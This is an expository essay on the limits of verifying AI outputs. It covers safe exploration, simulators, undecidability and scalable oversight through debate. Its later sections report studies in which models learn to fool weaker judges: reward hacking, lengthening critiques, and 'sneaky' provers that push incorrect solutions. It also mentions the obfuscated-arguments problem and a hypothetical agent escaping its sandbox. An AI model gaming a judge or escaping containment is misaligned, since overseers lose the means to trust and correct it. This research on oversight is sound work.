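Suppose each trial succeeds with probability *p*, destroys the agent with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves it free to try again. The chance that success comes on a particular trial after *k* harmless failures is (1 − *p* − *q*)^*k* × *p*. Adding this up over every *k* gives the chance that success comes before destruction:

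*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If each trial has a 0.01 chance of success (*p*) and a 0.05 chance of destroying the agent (*q*), the agent succeeds first with probability 0.01/0.06, or 1 in 6. With a sound verifier and harmless failures, the same agent would almost certainly succeed eventually. To have a 90% chance of succeeding first, its risk of destruction per trial can be at most a ninth of its chance of success. Hard problems therefore require very safe trials, just as they require verifiers with very low false-positive rates.

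The formula assumes that the agent learns nothing from harmless failures, whereas a careful agent would improve its odds. But training needs far more than one success. A modest GRPO run with 1,000 questions and eight attempts at each would involve 8,000 trials. If each trial had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving all of them would be 0.999^8,000, or about 0.03%. For a 90% chance of survival, the risk per trial would have to be about 1 in 76,000.

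Average reward can hide this problem. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on 1% of trips someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so a method that maximises the average for a single trip picks the direct route.

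A robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. It earns about 8,900 points on average over its lifetime. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

The average can mislead even when no outcome destroys the agent. Baumann and colleagues also describe a bet in which an agent starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each coin toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% per round. After two rounds, the agent has 225, 90, 90 or 36 points, with equal probability. The average is about 110, but three of the four outcomes are losses, and over many rounds almost every agent ends up with nearly nothing. They cite an experiment in which PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to play this game at a long-run loss. A firm that stakes its whole business on each expansion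 is in a similar position.

### Exploring without getting stuck

A learning agent can try to avoid actions it couldn't undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that the guarantees for most exploration methods depend on ergodicity, but most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. Their example is a robot helicopter, which can't recover on its own after a crash. Human beginners avoid crashing by lifting the helicopter just off the ground, where it will land safely if they switch it off.

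They turn this into a constraint. The agent explores from a home state until its operator recalls it at an unpredictable moment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then get the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over all the worlds the agent considers possible. The agent explores as much as it can within that limit.

Under this definition, safety is a property of policies, not states, because the same move can be harmless on the way to somewhere else and fatal if the agent keeps repeating it. The return policy must also rely only on what the agent knows. If an agent is sure that one of two exits leads home but can't tell which, a way back exists, but the agent has no safe plan for using it.

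Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter constraint that a computer can handle efficiently. In one example, this constraint overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

They tested the method on a simulated rover and a real height map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so descending into a crater could be a dead end. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and the score was how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

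| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much. Requiring certainty would have prevented any exploration. These results come from a single area, and the higher scores at lower safety levels came with a greater risk of losing the rover.

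The rover also started with a map from orbit and could measure slopes from a distance, so it could often recognise a trap without entering it. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) similarly starts from a set of states known to be safe and works outwards. Both methods let an agent extend its knowledge of what is safe, but someone has to provide the initial knowledge.

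A firm can run a similar trial by renting warehouse space for six months before buying. If the supplier's contract ends during that time, the mistake is survivable. But the firm learns little from renting about the costs of owning a building for twenty years.

### The price of a universal guarantee

An agent that could learn from experience in any environment, without prior knowledge, would come close to having a universal verifier. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under an assumption about the environment, such an agent would eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

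They consider agents that are "asymptotically optimal". In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if no agent could do better from inside the trap.

The proof also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings close to the maximum reward forever. If there were one, the agent could find it and stop exploring.

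The main step shows that the agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tries one sequence ten times and then never again. A computer could simulate an environment that matches the agent's experience exactly but in which the eleventh attempt leads to heaven. In that environment, the agent would fall short of the optimum forever. The guarantee covers every such environment, so the agent can't give up on a sequence after any number of attempts.

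Some of the actions the agent keeps trying may be dangerous. If a sequence of actions destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the agent survives *n* attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%. With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated, because an agent that can act freely in the real world normally has such opportunities. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that reach the optimum only on average over time.

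One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question.

The theorem concerns infinite time and a guarantee that no practical system has, so it doesn't predict that an agent trained on real-world results will destroy itself. An agent can avoid the conclusion by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives no reward until some unknown moment, after which it always gives 1, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to that moment never coming. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, the expected value of another attempt is at most about 0.46, so it stops. This behaviour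 is sensible, but it depends on the agent's initial probabilities.

Their proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor doesn't have to be especially good at the task but must avoid fatal mistakes, so a person again supplies the knowledge of what is survivable.

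### Sandboxes and simulators

People usually make trials safe by running them on a copy. Programmers test code in a sandbox, an isolated environment they can delete afterwards, and game-playing agents restart after a loss. Kambhampati points out that a simulator with a reset button can hide the fact that the real world doesn't have one. An agent can reach a high score in simulated Sokoban by ruining hundreds of puzzles, but this doesn't prepare it to move boxes in a real warehouse, where it can't start over.

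A sandbox also has to contain the agent. If an agent being tested for hacking ability escaped and broke into a real company's systems, restarting the test would not undo the break-in.

A simulator that contains the agent perfectly can still be wrong about the world. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments. Its simulator is deterministic, so the same run always gives the same result, but the researchers may still have missed a relevant premise or misdescribed what the agent would observe. If the simulated firm had no supplier contracts, for example, the warehouse would succeed in every run.

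When the simulator misses a dead end, it passes a bad plan, which is a false positive. If good plans are rare, many of the plans it passes will therefore be bad. Training can make this worse because it favours plans that do well in the simulator, including those that exploit its mistakes.

Someone also has to build the simulator, and language models can now do some of this work. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote simulators as ordinary programs from rules in plain language. These included simulators of a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a queue of patients. The system accepted a program if it had the right form and ran without breaking stated conditions. In a warehouse simulator, for example, one condition might be that stock never falls below zero. A second model could also check the program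 against the rules.

The accepted programs matched the hand-written originals exactly in all 24 simulations of 20 steps each. When a language model instead predicted each step itself, none of the 24 matched. Because errors compound, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time, while a correct program stays accurate throughout. The experiments used small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the largest models may not fail at step-by-step prediction.

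The simulators were also useful for training. In one experiment, a model learned from 128 tasks in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. It then scored 40% on 60 new tasks, while a model trained on corrupted answers scored 6%, so the benefit of training depended heavily on the simulator being right.

By "verified" in their title, Schwoebel and colleagues mean that a program respects the stated conditions and passes a set of test cases, not that it matches the real domain. Their checks accepted every program written by one weak 3-billion-parameter model, although none of the programs followed the rules correctly in every case. The researchers describe a simulator with slightly wrong rules as a confidently wrong teacher. They also limit their method to domains whose rules someone can write down, which already have formal verifiers or could have them. The company leading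 the team develops the framework used in the experiments, so independent replication would help.

If nobody knows the rules, an agent can try to infer them. *Tycho* (2026) does this for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The system writes a program that reproduces everything it has seen so far in a game, then searches that program for a route to the end of the level. A route that works in the program may fail in the game, because the program might be wrong about moves the agent hasn't tried. The agent therefore takes one action at a time and abandons the route if the next screen differs from the prediction. This limits the damage from a wrong program to about one step, though that step could still be fatal.

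*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) separates predictions from observations more strictly. Its agent keeps one record of facts it has observed and another of facts it has only predicted. It can use predictions to rule out plans, which saves time but may discard a good plan if a prediction is wrong. The final check on a plan uses only the observed facts, so a wrong prediction can't cause the agent to approve a bad plan. If the observed facts are correct and the checker is sound, any plan that passes is feasible.

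For the warehouse, this would mean reading the supplier's contract before signing a lease. Reading a contract takes little effort and does no harm, and it replaces a dangerous experiment with a safe one. But the agent has to know that contracts matter, and reading can't reveal whether customers will want faster delivery in three years.

### Late, noisy and unrepeatable results

Many outcomes give a poor training signal even when nobody is at risk. A warehouse takes years to show a profit or a loss, and by then the firm has made hundreds of other decisions that affected the same accounts. An outcome reward for a written solution also doesn't show which steps were responsible for the result, but there the model can try the same question again with different steps. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials that can't happen overnight, and they see a benefit in the delay,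 since it may slow AI systems' self-improvement.

Luck makes outcomes a noisy measure of whether a decision was good. Suppose a good decision to expand brings in £1 million more profit on average than a bad one, while fuel prices, rivals and the weather shift profits with a standard deviation of £3 million. If the firm counts any profit above the midpoint between the two averages as a success, this verifier will accept about 57% of good decisions and 43% of bad ones. The two rates differ by only about 0.13, so the training signal is weak.

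Enough trials would overcome random errors of this kind. But by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), detecting the difference would take about 220 good decisions and 220 bad ones, and no firm would open 440 warehouses to run that test. Pooling results from many firms would help, but their outcomes aren't independent. A recession that hit expanding firms hardest could make good decisions look bad across the whole sample.

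The conditions also change between trials. Baumann and colleagues note that when several agents learn at once, each faces an environment that shifts as the others adapt, so the same policy can bring different rewards later. If the first firm to offer next-day delivery in a region does well, its rivals may copy it. The tenth firm to try may then lose money, because the first firm's result, though accurate, is no longer a reliable guide.

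The choice of what to measure also matters. A robot can put a cup on the right shelf and knock over a vase on the way, and a sensor on the shelf will report success. The tutorial slides by Kambhampati include a study he co-authored on using a vision-language model to catch such behaviour in videos of robots. GPT-4V caught 69% of the undesirable behaviours, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid. The researchers needed a judge model because the result of the action didn't show whether the robot had done well.

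When results are slow, firms often watch an early indicator, such as orders in the first three months. But an indicator is a verifier with its own error rates, which a firm can measure only after it has seen the final outcomes of enough decisions. It has no such outcomes for a kind of decision it has never made before.

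## What verification costs and whether a universal verifier is possible

A program can check a Sudoku grid exactly in a tiny fraction of a second, while a firm that waits three years for a new warehouse's accounts gets only one noisy measure of whether the warehouse was a good decision. Jason Wei predicts in his "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

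Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is
- checking an answer takes seconds
- a checker can handle many answers at once
- the verdict tracks the answer's quality closely
- a checker can rank answers to the same problem, instead of only accepting or rejecting them

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side length 1. A program can measure any proposed packing, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon shows that the search is making progress. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, has done well on problems like this.

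Factoring large numbers meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. A computer can quickly confirm that two primes multiply to a given 600-digit number, but nobody has published an efficient way to find those primes on an ordinary computer. Rejecting a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so a model trained on such rejections would learn almost nothing.

This example doesn't refute the law, because the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. That restriction also makes the law hard to test, since a defender can call any unsolved task impossible. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But he also says that benchmarks without those properties would have trouble becoming popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks to compare against.

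### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of finding one number in a table in each of a million PDFs. Checking an answer means opening the PDF, finding the table and reading the number, which is the whole task. The essay describes having a second language model check the first as circular, because the second faces the same difficulty.

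Agreement between two verifiers is useful evidence only if they rarely make the same mistakes. A person can also check a random sample of the numbers. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample suggests the rate is below 1%. But it doesn't show which of the unchecked numbers are wrong.

Other tasks take far longer to check than to do. Wei's example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A language model could propose thousands of diets in a day. Existing knowledge of nutrition would quickly rule out many, but confirming that one of the rest improves health would still take a long trial.

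### Building a checker and running it

Wei points out that preparation can make checking cheaper. Writing good test cases for a programming task takes work, but a computer can then run them on any number of programs. If a verifier costs *B* to build and *c* to run once, *n* checks cost

*B* + *nc*

Suppose an expert needs half an hour to mark a memo, and a training run produces eight memos for each of 1,000 questions. Marking them all would take 4,000 hours. Writing a rubric for each question, at two hours per rubric, would take the expert 2,000 hours, and a judge model could then do the marking. Over ten passes through the questions, marking by hand would take 40,000 hours, while writing the rubrics would still take 2,000.

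A rubric saves no effort for a director who has only one memo to assess and might as well read it. If the model learns to exploit the rubric, the expert also has to do more work to repair it.

If someone supplies the verifier, a universal solver already exists in theory. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, describe a result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff. Let *A* be the best solver for a task, *T*_A the time it takes, and ℓ(*A*) its length in bits when written as a program. A universal solver can then finish within

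*T*_U ≤ 2^ℓ(*A*) × *T*_A

For a 100-bit solver, the factor is about 10^30. Learning helps by giving useful programs shorter descriptions. Shortening the solver's description to 20 bits would lower the factor to about a million.

Achille and Soatto say that their theory leaves out cases where the reward must itself be learned. The warehouse memo is one of those cases. A search could eventually generate every possible two-page memo, but it could not identify the best one.

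### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides everything. It applies to properties of what programs compute, such as always returning the right Fibonacci number. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

To prove the claim in the Fibonacci example, suppose a perfect checker existed. For any program *P*, one could write a new program that runs *P* to the end and then computes the requested Fibonacci number correctly. The new program works if *P* stops and returns nothing if *P* runs forever. One could therefore use the checker to determine whether *P* stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do for every *P*.

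The theorem still allows a sound checker that sometimes answers "unknown". It also allows a program to test a finite range of inputs within a time limit, or to check a proof that comes with the code, as Lean's kernel does.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verifiers from L0, where a model confirms its own answer, to L5, a verifier complete for any property, which Yin argues is impossible. Ordinary verifiers have what Yin calls a "completeness blind spot". For example, substituting 3 into *x*² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't show that −3 is another. Algebra can find every solution to this equation, but a doctor who confirms one diagnosis has no comparable way to rule out every other condition.

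Planning has a similar asymmetry. The validator VAL can check a 16-step plan by going through its 16 steps. To show that no plan exists, a program has to rule out every possible plan. By exhaustive search, that can mean examining all 501 arrangements of five blocks, or about 59 million arrangements of ten. Some goals can be ruled out without a search, such as one that puts block A on block B and block B on block A. But nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every unsolvable Sokoban puzzle.

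A reader can refute a memo's claim that no cheaper site is available by finding one cheaper site, but can confirm it only by checking every available site.

### The Kolmogorov complexity result

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that formal verifiers have a further limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

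Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a formal safety policy as one string, *x*. The statement *P*(*x*) says that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that, for any sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list, there is some size beyond which the theory cannot prove any statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

Suppose a theory proved that some specific string *x* has no description of 1,000,000 bits or fewer. A program could go through the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form, and print the string it mentions. That program needs only the search procedure, the theory's rules and the number 1,000,000, so it might be 10,000 bits long. It would then be a 10,000-bit description of that string, so the proved statement would be false. A sound theory can't prove a false statement, so it can't contain such a proof.

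The argument is valid, but it applies to the two claims joined together. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that no such theory can prove *K*(*x*) > *n* once *n* is large enough, so no such theory can prove that claim together with *P*(*x*) either. The theorem doesn't show that *P*(*x*) is unprovable by itself.

Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow. Suppose a policy requires a car's brake to be on, and each case records the camera footage and whether the brake was on. The footage can be arbitrarily complex, but a checker can certify every compliant case by reading the one bit that records the brake. This counterexample also fits Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful.

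Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. That may be good engineering, but a program that checks those proofs is also a fixed verifier, so the claimed limit would apply to it too. An example of true incompleteness is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Whether a refund went to the original payment method is not that kind of question. Hasan also assumes a formally stated policy, and writing one is often the hardest part in practice.

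### How a weak judge could check a stronger model

A universal judge would only have to be accurate enough in every domain, but current judges are not. *VerifyBench* (2025) tested verifiers across several domains and found that they generalised poorly between domains and were sensitive to how their input was structured. A judge may also have to assess work by a model more capable than itself, a problem known as scalable oversight.

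Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker model or a person judges which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to whether the documentation matches the installed version. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

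Debate could help a judge decide whether a plan exists without searching every possible plan. Suppose Alice claims a puzzle has a solution of about a million moves. She names the position halfway through, and Bob picks the half he thinks is impossible. Alice then names the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 20 rounds, only one move remains, and the judge checks whether it is legal. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one half is impossible in every round, so Bob can always win by choosing it.

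Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits the judge has to read. In one version of debate, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a faulty one. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge needs about 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed gate and three for its inputs and output. They prove that the number of bits grows only logarithmically for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

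These results assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. In the puzzle, Bob has to know which half is impossible, but a dishonest Alice might choose a midpoint so obscure that neither of them can tell. Bob could then know that her argument contains an error and still lose because he can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has occurred in experiments.

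Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper addresses this by changing Bob's job. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins, so Alice can't win just by making her argument impossible to follow.

The drawback is that some correct arguments fail. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice victory only if she can find a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If an argument needs all of 100 independent claims to be true, and Bob rates each one 99% likely, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. An argument supported by many overlapping tests is more robust. An honest Bob can defeat false arguments on average even without stability. The theorem also assumes that human judgements on the smallest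 questions are correct. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.

Prover-verifier games train a model to make its work easier for a weaker verifier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a "helpful" prover to convince a small verifier with correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover to convince it with incorrect ones, and the verifier to tell them apart. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the goal of such games is legible reasoning, while the goal of debate is true conclusions.

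Legible reasoning helps a verifier catch some kinds of error more than others. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has a verifier question a prover, finds that the verifier can catch a faulty inference without expertise by asking how one step follows from another, but needs its own knowledge of the subject to catch a false fact.

### What the debate experiments found

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and visual logic problems, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which only the proposer argues. Debate improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points for three of the pairs and had no clear effect for the other two.

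Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In the critic-judge pairs that met both conditions, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are a plausible hypothesis, since the study covered only five pairs.

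*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by having it debate itself in two roles. As Alice, it solved a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The model learned from both rewards, and the training never used the answer key.

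| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, and kept the judge reliable for much longer. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. This matters most in domains without an answer key, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

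But debate created another way to fool the judge. In early experiments, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also limited how well Bob could explain real errors. They think training with debate would probably lead to judge hacking without such limits.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while consultancy produced no improvement. The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

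Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more judges didn't reliably help the models. In panels of similar model judges, a judge that was alone in having the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it.

The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement instead of competing. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did about 3% to 4% worse with stronger judges.

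A critic of the warehouse memo with access to the firm's files could quote the clause that ends the supplier's contract, and a judge could confirm the quote by reading one line. But no line in those files would let the judge settle a dispute over demand in five years' time.

### Who checks the specification?

A method that makes checkers for any task first needs a specification, a statement of what counts as correct. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out, but someone has to notice that this requirement is missing.

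In traditional software verification, a person writes the specification and a program checks the code against it. Yin points out that language models now often write both the code and the specification. If a model misinterprets a request, both can contain the same error, and the code will pass the check. In Yin's experiments, a verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

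Yin therefore requires the standard of correctness to be independent of the system under test, which rules out using a second language model with the same weaknesses. Running code or taking a physical measurement gives better evidence, but someone still has to decide what to run or measure.

Automated tools can find some bad specifications by detecting contradictory requirements or showing the user an absurd answer that passes, such as an empty list. But they can't confirm that a specification captures everything the user wanted unless they already have a correct account of that. A general method for making checkers can therefore reduce the work of writing specifications, but it still depends on information from users about what they want.

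### True statements that nobody needs

A specification can define truth exactly without measuring a result's value. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced and verified an equation containing π, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function. The equation simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2, but a proof checker would accept it just as it would accept an important theorem.

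One model represents mathematics as a set of true statements, *F*, that contains an unknown set of valuable ones, *H*. The literature gradually reveals some members of *H*. A generator sees these examples and can use a perfect verifier to check whether any statement is in *F*. The verifier's answers depend only on *F*, so they are the same for every candidate version of *H* within it and provide no information about which version is right. That information has to come from the examples.

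The verifier is still useful because it lets a generator cover all the valuable statements without ever outputting a false one, which is impossible in general without a verifier. The generator's unavoidable errors are then trivial truths instead of falsehoods.

Li and colleagues also calculate how many trivial truths are necessary in a special case. In this case, whole numbers represent true statements, and only every third even number appears in the literature. Either only those numbers represent valuable statements or all even numbers do, and the generator can't determine which.

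A generator that outputs only finitely many trivial statements must eventually output only the kind of statement that the literature reports. In the worst case, half of those statements appear in the literature first, so the generator covers only a sixth of the even numbers. If it also keeps trying the other even numbers, it can cover all of them too, for a total of five sixths, while outputting at most 1,000 trivial statements among its first million.

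The exact fractions depend on this artificial case and on infinite time. The model also treats value as a fixed set, whereas mathematicians' interests change. But the basic point about the verifier doesn't depend on those fractions. Most of the OpenAI manuscripts Kevin Buzzard looked at did not seem relevant to his area, and checking them in Lean would not have changed that.

### When people disagree about what is correct

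Wei's first condition is that everyone agrees on what a good answer is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if this condition fails because an answer's acceptability depends on something missing from the input, no verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same question and answer can be perfectly accurate. The same answer can be acceptable in one case and unacceptable in another, but the verifier gives the same verdict in both. Having many acceptable answers doesn't by itself cause this problem, because a verifier can accept them all.

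Sometimes the missing information is easy to add. Whether someone may legally record a phone call depends on where they are, so a verifier needs the location as well as the question. Some of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians may have similar causes, such as different assumptions about the patient, and some may be ordinary error, which more evidence or a good debate could correct.

Suppose the second warehouse would save the firm money but cost 40 people their jobs at the old site. Six directors would accept a memo recommending it and four would reject it, although all ten agree on the facts. A verifier given only the question and the memo must disagree with at least four of them. Adding each director's priorities to the input would let it predict every director's verdict, but the firm still has to make one decision.

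The directors can settle the matter by voting. The vote gives the verifier a standard to apply, but it isn't evidence that the four who lost were mistaken. Setting the weights in a rubric involves the same kind of choice. If cost savings have a weight of 5 and jobs a weight of 2, a memo in favour of the new warehouse may score higher than one against it. Swapping the weights could reverse the result even if the facts stayed the same.
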